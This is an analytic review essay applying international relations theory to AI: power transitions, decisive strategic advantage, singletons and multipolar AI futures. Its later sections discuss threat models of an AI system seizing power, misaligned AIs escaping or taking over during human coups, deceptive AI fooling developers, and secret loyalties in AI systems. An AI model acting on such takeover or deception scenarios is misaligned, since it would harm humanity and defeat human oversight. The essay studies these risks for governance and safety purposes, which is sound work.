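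Monteiro (2011), in *Unrest Assured*, replies that the United States had been at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years since 1989. The first two decades of unipolarity made up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the country's years at war. Monteiro accepts that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one, but argues that the leader can still fight weaker states and that weaker states can fight each other. The leader gets into wars if its strategy is to defend or expand its position, and weaker states fight each other if it withdraws. Monteiro offers this as a theory with illustrations, and admits that the unipolar period is too short for a proper test.

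Part of the disagreement comes from the word "stability". According to Monteiro, Waltz used it in 1964 to mean both durability and peaceful change, then in 1979 to mean durability alone, and in 1993 called the earlier usage a mistake. Wohlforth went back to the 1964 meaning. Calling a distribution of power "stable" may therefore mean that it will last or that few people will die.

Wohlforth's and Monteiro's evidence has little bearing on a unipolar outcome in the AI sense, because other nuclear powers could still deter the United States. Monteiro says his theory would not apply to a leader that could control how all other states behave abroad. Such a leader might fight fewer wars than the United States did after 1989, because nobody could resist, but its subjects would have much less protection if it treated them badly.

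Monteiro's article is clearly written and free to read. *American Primacy in Perspective* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2002), also free, makes the case for American dominance to a general audience. Critics in a later *Foreign Affairs* exchange object that a state has never needed to match the leader to count as a great power, only to be able to make a good showing in a war.

### The pyramid and the challenger

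A. F. K. Organski argued in *World Politics* (1958), against the balance-of-power theorists, that a large gap in power between the leading state and all others keeps the peace, and that near-equality is dangerous. He later developed the theory with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger*.

Organski pictures the world as a pyramid, with the dominant state at the top, the great powers just below it and weaker states further down. The dominant state and its friends set up the international order and take most of the benefits. A country that industrialises later finds the benefits already allocated, and the leader offers it only a small share. If it is powerful and dissatisfied, and expects to keep growing, it may try to take the top position by force. Organski therefore sees the weaker state as the likely aggressor, whereas balance-of-power theorists worry about the stronger one.

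The other disagreement is about where power comes from. Organski argues that it comes mainly from within a country, through a large population, a productive economy and a government able to collect and direct national resources. He gives alliances less weight because they cannot offset decades of growth. Organski and Kugler also ask why Britain, the traditional "balancer" of Europe, would have joined the weaker side to restore equality if every state wants as much power as it can get. Britain could instead have helped one coalition crush the other and then dominated both.

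A common rule of thumb is that a power transition starts when the challenger reaches 80 per cent of the leader's capacity. *U.S.–China Competition*, a journal article that updates Organski's measures, puts China's economy at $19.4 trillion, or 72 per cent of America's $26.9 trillion. It also reports that by 2020 China's output in advanced industries was 139 per cent of America's. Depending on the measure, China has therefore either not yet entered the dangerous period or passed through it some time ago. The article is a useful summary of the theory, and quotes Organski's 1958 forecast that China would become the most serious threat to Western supremacy. But it describes the two countries and does not test whether parity causes war.

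### What the historical test found

*The War Ledger* does test it, using national output as the main measure of power between 1860 and 1975. Organski and Kugler looked for wars that had a great power on each side, killed very large numbers of soldiers and cost the loser territory or population. They found five but dropped the Napoleonic Wars for lack of data, which left the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. They then divided the years into periods of roughly two decades and compared pairs of states contending for the top position.

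| Power of the two contenders | Pairs | Pairs that went to war |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| One overtaking the other | 10 | 5 |

Contenders fought only when one was overtaking the other, and half of the pairs in that position did fight. Chance alone would put all five warring pairs in the last row only about once in sixty tries if the twenty pairs were independent, but they are not. The five came from at most four wars, and Germany's fights with Britain and Russia were hardly separate events.

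The table also doesn't fit Organski's original theory neatly. Six pairs were roughly equal and stayed at peace, so in this sample the danger came from one side overtaking the other, not from equality itself. Organski had also expected challengers to attack before they caught up, but Organski and Kugler found that the wars came after the overtaking.

Critics have objected to the choice of cases. The criteria leave out the war of 1866, in which Prussia and Italy defeated Austria, and the pattern holds only for the states that Organski and Kugler classed as contenders, not for the other great powers. With so few wars, counting one or two cases differently would change the result a good deal. Jack Levy's survey chapter *War and Peace* describes a long decline in the number of great-power wars, along with a rise in how many people each one kills. Because these wars have become rare, more data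 will not be available soon. Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama reran the analysis in 1988 and found a link between overtaking and war among great powers in general. Their result supports the idea that shifts in power are dangerous, but gives less support to the idea that the state at the top has a special role.

Dissatisfaction is harder to measure. The American economy overtook Britain's in the late nineteenth century without a war, and power transition theorists explain this by saying that the United States was content with the order Britain had built. That may be true, but the explanation is circular unless someone can measure contentment without looking at whether a war happened. Organski and Kugler did not measure it in their test. Woosang Kim later tried to do so by comparing each challenger's alliances with the dominant state's, and Suzanne Werner and Kugler tried by looking for unusually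 fast military build-ups. But a state that expects a war for some other reason will also look for new allies and buy weapons, so neither measure isolates dissatisfaction with the international order.

Two other findings in the book bear on AI. Organski and Kugler report that defeated countries recovered their old growth path in less than two decades, which they call the phoenix factor. If so, winning a great war did not secure a lasting lead, though a victor with a decisive strategic advantage could stop the loser from rebuilding. They also find that nuclear arsenals have changed states' behaviour less than most people assume, which contradicts Waltz. The book is not free, but a long extract from the first chapter is online and explains the theory well. The later chapters need some patience with statistics.

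### Why a shift in power can start a war

Organski's theory needs a dissatisfied challenger, but James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) shows how a shift in power could cause a war even if neither state cared about its status. Fearon argues that war destroys people and property, so there should always be some division of whatever is in dispute that both sides prefer to fighting. He concludes that rational states miss such deals mainly for two reasons. Each may hide its true strength to bargain better, or neither may trust the other to keep the deal later. He calls the second reason a commitment problem.

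Suppose a leading state and a rising state must divide something worth 100 in this decade and another 100 in the next. A war reduces each side's total by 10, and the winner takes everything from then on. The leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning now, but only a 20 per cent chance in the next decade.

If the leader attacks now, it can expect 80 per cent of 200, minus 10, which is 150. If it waits, it can get at most the full 100 this decade. In the next decade the rising state could fight and expect 80 per cent of 100, minus 10, which is 70, so it will leave the leader no more than 30. The leader therefore attacks, because waiting is worth at most 130 and attacking is worth 150.

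| | Leader gets | Rising state gets |
|---|---:|---:|
| War now | 150 | 30 |
| The best peace the leader can rely on | 130 | 70 |
| A deal that both prefer to war: all 100 now and 60 later for the leader | 160 | 40 |

The deal in the last row is better for both states than war now. But in the second decade, the rising state would have to accept 40 when it could get 70 by fighting. It cannot credibly promise to do that, and no authority exists to enforce such a promise. The leader would be starting a preventive war against a state that might have no hostile plans.

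The result depends on the size and speed of the shift. With these numbers, the leader does better to attack only if its chance of winning will fall below 40 per cent. If it will fall to 60 per cent, waiting can be worth up to 170, and the two sides can reach a deal. The result also depends on the cost of war. If war costs each side 40 instead of 10, attacking is worth 120 and waiting up to 160, so the leader waits. The high cost of war is one possible reason why nuclear weapons might have kept the United States and the Soviet Union at peace through large changes in their relative strength.

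Fearon's article shows that rational states could fight a war of this kind, but not that such wars are common. It is mostly prose, and a reader who can follow the example above can follow the article. Several university websites have free copies.

Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that major wars typically start when a dominant military power believes it faces a deep and inevitable decline and decides to fight while it still can. In his account, Germany in 1914 feared Russia, whose population, industry and railways were growing fast. Organski instead treats Germany as a rising challenger to Britain. Germany was gaining on Britain and losing ground to Russia, so both descriptions are accurate, and the war is hard to use as evidence for either theory.

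Copeland also argues that where there are several great powers, a declining state needs a large military advantage before it attacks, because it may have to fight the others as well. Where there are only two, it has one opponent to beat, so it may attack even when the two are about equal. This is a good reason to doubt Waltz's preference for two powers.

States often decline quietly, which is the strongest evidence against Copeland as a general guide. Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent, in *Graceful Decline?* (2011), studied eighteen great powers that had declined sharply relative to others since 1870, and most of them cut their commitments. The Soviet Union gave up its empire in Eastern Europe without a major war. Copeland can reply that these states did not meet all his conditions, especially the combination of military superiority and certain decline. But leaders' beliefs about the future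 are hard to establish from archives, as the dispute over Germany in 1914 shows. Copeland's book is long and not free, but its opening chapters contain the theory.

### Applying the theories to AI

Power transition theory is an obvious way to think about AI, because Organski treated power as something that countries produce at home. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (preprint, August 2026) makes this argument about the United States and China. AI affects the sources of power that Organski counted (population, the economy and political capacity), so it could change how fast each country's power grows. For example, AI that does the work of millions of people would make a small or ageing population less of a handicap.

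For example, if China's economy is 72 per cent of America's and grows two percentage points faster each year, it passes the 80 per cent mark in a little over five years. If AI then added three points to American growth and nothing to China's, the ratio would start to fall by about one per cent a year. The preprint is conceptual and has not been peer reviewed. It proposes a way to study the question, but nobody has yet tested whether AI has changed the course of a power transition.

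*National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021), a free paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes three ways a major innovation changes power. It can create new sources of power, as the internal combustion engine did with oil. It can change how much an old source is worth, as modern navies did when they made oceans a weaker barrier against attack. It can also change what states try to do. Before the Industrial Revolution, a country usually had to conquer land to get much richer, but afterwards it could build factories instead.

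For AI, the new sources of power include computing power and organisations that can use AI well. Daniels and Chang think that medium-sized powers may sometimes adopt an innovation faster than large ones, and that AI's need for data may help authoritarian governments that already monitor their citizens. They also doubt that any universal measure of power exists, since Japan in 1938 had about half of America's population and a tenth of its output, yet built a navy that could challenge the United States. If they are right, an 80 per cent threshold based on output means rather little, especially while AI is changing what output is worth. They fairly describe their ideas as early thinking rather than definitive results. Some of the technical material has dated, but the framework is easy to read and still useful.

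OpenAI published a paper on the subject in February 2026. According to Laird (2026), in *AI and International Security*, its researchers interviewed former US defence secretaries and national security advisers, among others. They concluded that AI would matter most through its effect on the foundations of national power, more than through autonomous weapons or cyber operations. Interviews are a sensible way to learn what experienced officials expect, but they do not test whether those expectations are right. OpenAI also has an interest in its product being seen as important.

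Private companies own much of the relevant capacity, which is a problem for all of these applications. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that the US government invested roughly $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI was more than $109 billion in 2024. Organski's third ingredient, a government's ability to collect and direct resources, is therefore very important, because a country can be home to the leading companies even if its government can't use what they build.

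In *Understanding change in times of crises*, He, Wivel and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic than most power transition theorists. They think that America's relative decline is probably inevitable but that a major war with China is unlikely, because nuclear deterrence and current military technology favour defence. They also expect AI to spread power to companies and other organisations outside government. A breakthrough that gave one great power a foolproof offensive capability could change this, but they consider that unlikely in the near term because advanced technology spreads quickly. The article is open access and readable, but its argument about AI depends heavily on the untested assumption that this spread will be quick.

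If such a breakthrough were coming, the older theories would lead to conflicting predictions about the risk of war. Organski would expect a widening American lead to make war less likely, because China would have less hope of overtaking. Fearon's reasoning implies that the period before the lead becomes decisive could be the most dangerous, because China would be the declining power and might prefer to fight, or to sabotage the American projects, while it still could. The historical tests cannot settle this, because they compare national economies over decades and include no case in which one great power pulled so far ahead of another within a few years.

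## The case that one actor will pull ahead

The best-known argument that AI could open such a gap is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, mainly in the chapter "Decisive strategic advantage". He argues that the leader need not start out richer or larger than its rivals, and that the outcome depends on how long the last stage of AI development takes compared with the time lag between the first project and the second. The book is not free, but the chapter is fourteen pages of plain prose. *Superintelligence reading group*, a free online guide, covers the chapter in week 7 and the later formation of a singleton in week 19.

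### How a small lead could become a large one

Bostrom calls the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence the "takeoff". To estimate how far other projects might lag behind the leader, he compares when the United States and the Soviet Union acquired six technologies, including the atomic bomb and the satellite. The second country trailed by one month for human spaceflight and by up to five years for the others, the longest lag being for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. If lags in AI are similar, the leader will finish a takeoff of a few days before anyone else has begun, but several projects will go through a takeoff of decades together.

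In a takeoff of intermediate length, one project may or may not pull ahead. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year, with the second project six months behind the first. Progress is fairly slow for nine months, until the "crossover", after which the AI's own work drives most of its improvement. Progress is then very fast for the last three months.

| Month | Leader | Follower |
|---:|---|---|
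| 0 | Reaches human level | Six months short of human level |
| 9 | Reaches the crossover | Three months past human level |
| 12 | Becomes strongly superintelligent | Still three months short of the crossover |
| 18 | Has been superintelligent for six months | Becomes strongly superintelligent |

The lag stays at six months, but the difference in ability becomes enormous after month 9. Bostrom compares the two projects to cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap between them widens once the first is over the top. As the last row shows, the world will have two superintelligences unless the leader stops the follower by month 18, so the argument holds only if the leader is able and willing to act within a few months.

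Bostrom also thinks a rival would find it hard to copy the leader. Companies and governments leak because their employees have interests of their own, and a competitor can hire or bribe them. The parts of an AI system might have no goals apart from the system's, so none would have a reason to sell its secrets. Even a rival that could watch everything the leader did might need months to switch to a better method. Theft is a problem for this argument, since a rival that steals a finished model can simply run it. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner warns that China could steal and run American models unless the companies that build them greatly improve their security.

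Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, answers Bostrom's arguments one by one. The takeoff may be slow, a rival may find its own route, and the leader may run into diminishing returns while the others catch up. Turning a discovery into a weapon also takes time. Chemists in Germany discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but nobody tested a bomb until July 1945. In an interval like that, a rival only needs to develop a way to stop the leader from conquering it, which usually takes less time than developing the means to conquer the leader.

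That last point is Wu's best, but superintelligence might cut the seven years to a few months, which would leave the follower less time too. The dissertation shows that a single winner is not inevitable, but Bostrom never claimed that it was.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) restates Bostrom's argument as numbered propositions to refute it, and objects that he never defines intelligence in a measurable way. This gap matters because the table gives the lead only in months, while whether one side can overrule the other depends on what the leader can do to the follower's computers, factories and missiles in that time.

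### From a lead in AI to power over other states

In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his series, Aschenbrenner argues from the Gulf War of 1991 that a technological lead can decide a war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet the American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. He attributes the difference to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology.

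He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. If so, each year of lead is worth at least ten years of ordinary progress, and two or three years would give the leader the coalition's advantage over Iraq. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and even after that defeat Saddam Hussein stayed in power for twelve more years. The coalition could destroy his army, but overruling him would have required more sacrifice than it was willing to make.

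Aschenbrenner expects that, in an attack on a nuclear power, better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage warheads, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Fearon's points about decoys and the impossibility of rehearsing a disarming strike apply to all of these. Both men are guessing about weapons that do not exist, but Aschenbrenner has the harder case to make because an attack fails if even a few warheads get through.

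The economic part of his argument requires less new science. He thinks automated labour could raise growth to tens of per cent a year. If two economies start out equal and one grows at 30 per cent a year while the other grows at 3, the first will be about ten times as large after ten years. In Glaser and Kaufmann's terms, the smaller one would no longer be safe even if an attacker had to spend three times as much as the defender. But the gap takes a decade to open, and the slower economy would have to go all that time without adopting the same technology.

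### Whether the leader would take control

Bostrom looks for evidence in the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He thinks the country may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one. It could have built bombs as fast as possible and threatened to destroy the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a short magazine summary of the argument, notes that people on both the left and the right supported preventive war, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann.

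The United States could also have traded its nuclear monopoly for a strong international authority, and in 1946 it proposed a version of this, the Baruch plan. A United Nations agency would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology, and the great powers would have given up their veto over punishing violators. Stalin refused, since the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies.

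Bostrom explains why the Americans didn't use force by listing several things that hold people back. A government will not usually stake all its territory on a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold gain. Leaders follow moral rules, and they know that revolutions rarely turn out as planned. Conspirators also have to fear each other. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and shut out the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can shut out the remaining twenty-five. Finally, a nuclear war of conquest would have done appalling harm.

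An AI system might have none of these inhibitions. It might want ever more resources, understand the consequences of a takeover better than any general, and have no fellow conspirators. Better technology would also make a takeover less destructive. Bostrom imagines a country that could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone, and thinks it would be much more tempted to strike first than President Truman was.

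These reasons apply to an AI system acting for itself but much less to a government that owns one, except for the lower cost and perhaps the clearer foresight. A president with a superintelligence would still be constrained by voters, generals and personal scruples. Wu thinks even an AI might hold back if it has several goals and controlling the world serves only some of them.

The American nuclear monopoly may not have been decisive. The United States had only about fifty bombs in 1948, and the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a LessWrong discussion, one contributor guesses that the public would not have accepted killing millions of people in a war that was not in self-defence. According to the discussion, the Soviet Union had 300 to 400 warheads by 1953, after which a preventive war was out of the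 question. The usual estimate is nearer 120, but that was enough to devastate Western Europe. If the United States could not have imposed its will without unacceptable harm, we can learn little from its restraint about what an actor with a truly decisive strategic advantage would do.

A singleton could also form later. In his chapter on multipolar scenarios, Bostrom suggests that several powers might survive the arrival of superintelligence, and that a later breakthrough might then put one of them on top or they might all unite by treaty. In his 2005 note, he wrote that a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, and pointed to the long progression from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city states and nation states. This trend is weak evidence, because the number of independent countries has risen sharply since 1945 as empires broke up. Bostrom also acknowledges that, while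 surveillance and reliable lie detection would help a singleton to form, widespread cryptography might hinder it.

### The dominance doctrine

Amadori and colleagues call the belief that the first builder of superintelligence will gain overwhelming power the "dominance doctrine", and contrast it with two rivals. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" largely agree about how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will be, but they expect humans to lose control of it. Under the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over much of the work people do without giving anyone the means to defeat everyone else. Evidence that superintelligence is controllable would therefore favour the dominance doctrine over the extinction doctrine, but would not persuade someone who doubts that AI can overturn the military balance.

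The classification is useful, though people don't always fit it. Amadori and colleagues count Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, among the believers in dominance because he hopes that democracies can turn a temporary lead in AI into a "durable advantage", but he also signed the 2023 statement that they cite as an expression of the extinction doctrine. They concede that many experts hedge. They are not neutral, since they work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture. Their paper is free and easy to read.

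They quote an Anthropic pitch to investors, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The pitch refers to "companies", so even this forecast was of a small leading group rather than a single winner. It is also hard to reconcile with oiip's finding that open-source models keep catching up within months.

The doctrine has had some official support. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) rejects a national project that seeks a decisive strategic advantage, but examines the idea in detail because some important decision makers take it seriously. It covers, for example, whether such a project could win through persuasion and propaganda alone.

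### Whether one actor should pull ahead

Someone could believe that one actor will pull ahead and still dread the result. Bostrom writes that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. The main attraction of a good one is that it could end arms races. It could enforce a rising state's promise not to exploit its future power, which nobody can enforce in Fearon's account of preventive war. If countries formed one by agreement before anybody had a decisive lead, it might also share the benefits of AI more evenly than a lone winner would.

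Bostrom's main worry about a singleton is that everyone would depend on one government. People can leave a badly run state, and its neighbours can overtake it or set a better example. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and it might last forever if its surveillance were good enough.

Aschenbrenner makes a narrower case, partly on safety grounds, for a lead held by the United States and its democratic allies. If the leader finds halfway through the intelligence explosion that it needs six months to make its systems safe, a two-year lead would let it stop and still be eighteen months ahead. With only a two-month lead, stopping would put it four months behind, so it would probably press on.

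Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. They would accept limits on dangerous AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody will interfere in their affairs. He thinks an earlier treaty between equals would collapse. If a few months of secret AI work could give one side a decisive advantage, the temptation to cheat would be far greater than it was with nuclear weapons in the 1980s, when a country that secretly built more gained little because the other side still had thousands.

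*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives some reason to think a treaty is possible. In its model, two self-interested countries choose whether to race based on the gap between them and the risk that superintelligence causes a catastrophe, which the paper puts at 15 per cent. Racing is the only stable outcome under some conditions, as Aschenbrenner expects, but under others both countries prefer to pause, or each would pause if it could trust the other to do the same. The result therefore depends heavily on how dangerous governments believe superintelligence is.

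Aschenbrenner cites as a precedent the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology and backed the rules with its military power. This only partly supports him. The Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968, almost twenty years after the American monopoly ended, and the Soviet Union helped to draft it. While it was the only nuclear power, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which failed.

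Rivals may also attack before they hear the offer. Aschenbrenner admits that the incentives for a first strike will be "tremendous", since a country falling behind will want to disable the leader's data centres before the lead becomes permanent. He hopes the deal will prevent this. But the rival may still hope to win until the outcome is clear, and after that nobody could force the United States to keep its word, which is Fearon's commitment problem with the leader as the side that can't be trusted.

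Bostrom gives an example of how hard it is to believe a rival's offer to share a strategic technology. At Reykjavik in 1986, Ronald Reagan proposed to share his planned missile defences with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not take him seriously, because the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists credible guarantees of non-aggression and benefit sharing among the possible ways to win without violence, but as matters for research.

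The leader might not use its lead to work on safety either. If a few months can be decisive, six months is a lot to give up. The leader would also have to trust its own estimate of how far behind its rival is, and a single undetected theft could cut a two-year lead to two months. The reply is that a long lead at least lets a country choose to slow down, which it can't do in a close race. This is a good reason to prefer a long lead to a short one, but it doesn't justify everything a country might do to get a long lead.

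A bid for dominance may also unite other countries against the leader. Wohlforth argued that in the 1990s the United States was too far ahead for opposition to be worthwhile. But Russia and China could safely tolerate American primacy because their nuclear weapons still protected them. A country that expects to lose that protection has much more reason to resist while it can.

The forum post *Counter considerations on AI arms races* objects that people who want the United States to win assume its values are better than other countries', or don't care what is good for those countries. Aschenbrenner thinks democracies should win, but he says this is because he doesn't know which values are right and wants a society where people can disagree and correct their mistakes. This works only if the winner remains a democracy, and Amadori and colleagues warn that whoever controls a superintelligence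 could stage a coup at home.

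## The case that several powers are safer than one

One argument for having several powers is that whoever controls a single dominant AI could use it to stage a coup. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give another, which applies even if no human controls the AI. They tentatively conclude that people would be safer among many power-seeking AI systems than under one. Much depends on how many of the systems are aligned, meaning that their values fit with humanity's.

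### One draw or many

Suppose each new AI has a ten per cent chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity's chances are ten per cent. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that humanity may survive if a "critical mass" of AIs is aligned, even if most are not. People could also form coalitions with AIs that have other goals, much as small states gain influence through alliances.

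The argument depends heavily on how large the critical mass would have to be, but they don't estimate it. This table gives the chance of reaching two possible thresholds if each AI independently has a ten per cent chance of counting towards the threshold.

| Number of AIs | Chance that at least 5% are aligned | Chance that at least 20% are aligned |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
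| 100 | 98% | 0.2% |

A hundred AIs are much safer than one if one aligned AI in twenty is enough to protect people, but far more dangerous if it takes one in five, because the aligned share of a large population will be close to ten per cent. The share needed depends largely on the offence-defence balance. A small minority of aligned AIs can protect people if defence is easy, but probably not if attack is easy.

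The draws are also unlikely to be independent. Developers train their systems on similar data with similar methods, so a mistake that misaligns one system may misalign them all. In the extreme case either all hundred are aligned or none are, and humanity's chances are back to ten per cent. If five companies each run twenty copies of one model, there are only five draws, and the chance that any AI is aligned is 41 per cent.

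Developers could make their systems more different from each other, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that it might then be harder to align them all with the same method. Variety might still be worthwhile if it makes it more likely that at least one system is aligned. That likelihood is 40 per cent for ten independent systems that each have a five per cent chance of being aligned, but only ten per cent for ten identical systems that each have a ten per cent chance, because identical systems would all succeed or fail together.

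The argument is much weaker if alignment is easy. If each AI has a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, a group of ten will include at least one misaligned AI 65 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a single AI. A commenter on the forum post *Multipolar AI is Underrated* (2025) notes that having more AIs makes it more likely that at least one is well aligned, but also that at least one is badly aligned. The commenter adds that people who could never defeat a superintelligence might still decide a fight between two of them. That could give people influence, but only if the two sides were nearly equal and people had something useful to contribute.

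Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that AIs might fight long, pointless wars in which humanity is a "civilian casualty". Suppose ten AIs give humanity a 65 per cent chance of having an ally, but conflict between them has a two per cent chance of killing everyone each year. After about 93 years, the chance that humanity has an ally and is still alive falls below the ten per cent chance with a single AI. They acknowledge that if such conflict is likely enough, it could be safer to take the risk once, with a single AI.

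Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument is a poor reason to start more AI projects, because they doubt that more projects would make people safer overall. More projects would make a multipolar outcome more likely by shortening the lag between the first AI and the second, which matters in their model of attack and defence times. But they would also make it harder for humanity to decide never to build power-seeking AI, or to detect and disable such systems before they escape. The draft is free to read, and its second section gives the safety argument in a few pages without equations.

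### Power over people at home

An AI that does what its owner wants can still be dangerous if the owner wants to be a dictator. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country. Someone who seizes power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but troops did not storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within days. Such refusals would matter much less if AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials.

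Davidson and colleagues worry about leaders who replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. They also worry that someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the government and army later use. Their third worry is that a few people might have sole access to the AI that is best at planning, hacking and designing weapons. The safeguards they propose include rules against using AI to help with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to powerful systems for more than one group.

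Most of this has more to do with how a country divides power internally than with the number of great powers. The United States and China could both become dictatorships and the world would still be multipolar. Having several AI companies, along with courts and a legislature that have capable AI of their own, would protect citizens. But broader access also lets more people use AI to build weapons.

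A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human attempt to seize power using AI could lead to an AI takeover. The plotters would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily ask other people to keep it in check, so a misaligned AI could take power for itself.

Participants in *Fear of centralized power vs fear of misaligned AGI*, another LessWrong discussion, disagree about whether concentrated power is so bad. One says that the half of the world now ahead in AI has done well with centralised power for a couple of centuries. Another replies that this power is limited by rules and shared among many people, so even the person at the top and a few allies struggle to make the whole system do much. This seems right, and an AI that carries out one person's wishes would have none of those restraints.

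The research organisation Forethought offers the coups report for free. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) is an easier introduction to the argument. It is a long podcast interview with a free transcript.

### Room to correct mistakes

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) that if one AI will control everything, its makers have to get its values right the first time. If there are many AIs of roughly equal power, developers can learn from the first one's faults when they build the second.

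Millidge points out that almost nobody foresaw what today's language models would be like. The alignment researchers of 2015 would probably have failed if they had needed to align GPT-4 without seeing it or its predecessors. After a few years of trial and error with earlier systems, developers had methods that worked reasonably well. This is good evidence that practice helps, but those early systems could not take over the world, and developers may not survive to learn from the failure of a system that could.

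He compares misaligned AIs to criminals. Every society has some, but they rarely destroy it, because everyone else can restrain them. But if attack is much easier than defence, a single rogue AI can do immense damage before the others respond.

Millidge also expects rivals to unite against a leader, as players often do in strategy games. If the leading AI has 40 per cent of all power and five others have 12 per cent each, the leader can beat any one of them but not all five together. But Waltz warned that threatened powers may not unite in time.

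In a speculative essay, Millidge observes that measures that protect computers and factories from a misaligned AI will also protect misaligned AIs from an aligned one that wants to shut them down. Good defences could therefore make a multipolar outcome more likely, whether or not it is safer. Millidge notes that writers have usually considered a world of many AIs worse for alignment, partly because competition might erode good values even without a war.

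*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on emerging technologies, applies similar reasoning to human institutions. A single organisation in charge of AGI could lock in values that much of humanity rejects. Its top post would be so valuable that it would attract ruthless people, and a single accident or theft at the organisation could be catastrophic. The essay also argues that outsiders catch errors, since the public has found faults in released AI models that developers and contractors missed despite extensive testing. A single organisation would probably do less testing than many rivals would, and so be easier for a deceptive AI to fool.

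These are good reasons to let outsiders inspect AI systems, though a single organisation could allow that too. The essay's historical claim, that concentrated rule tends to go with totalitarianism and abuse, rests on governments that had foreign rivals, including several of the worst. The essay fairly lists the dangers of multipolar futures, including the spread of dangerous biotechnology, and claims only that these futures deserve more attention. Foresight offers grants for work on them, so it isn't a neutral judge. The essay is free and needs no background knowledge, but it covers many ideas in very little depth.

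In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler questions whether anyone needs to build a single powerful AI agent. He describes an alternative called comprehensive AI services, in which each service performs a particular kind of task, such as translating a document or designing a chip, with limited time and resources. Developing new services is also a task, so services can speed up AI research. Together, they could do everything a superintelligence could do, although no single system would have goals of its own.

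If Drexler is right, we can avoid both a single ruler and a crowd of power-seeking AIs. The main objection is that customers may prefer an agent that handles a whole project to a set of tools they have to manage. The Foresight essay accepts that developers are moving towards more agentic systems, but expresses hope that specialised scientific tools will spread quickly enough to compete. Drexler's report is free and about two hundred pages long, but its short numbered sections are easy to sample.

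### Making attack a bad bet

A balance among several powers lasts only if attacking the others is a bad idea. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants societies to bring this about by speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving anyone power over others. In the essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), he calls this approach "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defence, decentralisation and democracy, among other things. His examples of such technologies include vaccines, better indoor air, secure software and tools for checking information.

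In Jervis's terms, Buterin wants to move the world towards a balance that favours defence. His essay is free, long and written for a general audience. The Foresight essay describes a working example of such a defence, an operating system core called seL4. It gives each part of a computer only the access it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one part does not get the rest. Mathematical proofs confirm that the parts stay separate, and systems built on seL4 held out in a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. But isolating cities and power grids from weapons is much harder than isolating the parts of a computer.

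Drexler's newsletter essay *Coercive Cooperation* applies the idea to the great powers. He argues that when AI makes the future very uncertain, states cannot carefully work out how much strength they need for deterrence, so a state that seeks peace through strength will act much like one that seeks superiority. He proposes that the powers aim for defences that make all of them secure. He thinks advanced AI could solve most of the technical problems, and that it will be harder to overcome institutional inertia and habits formed over thousands of years of conflict. Diplomats between the world wars tried to separate offensive from defensive weapons and failed.

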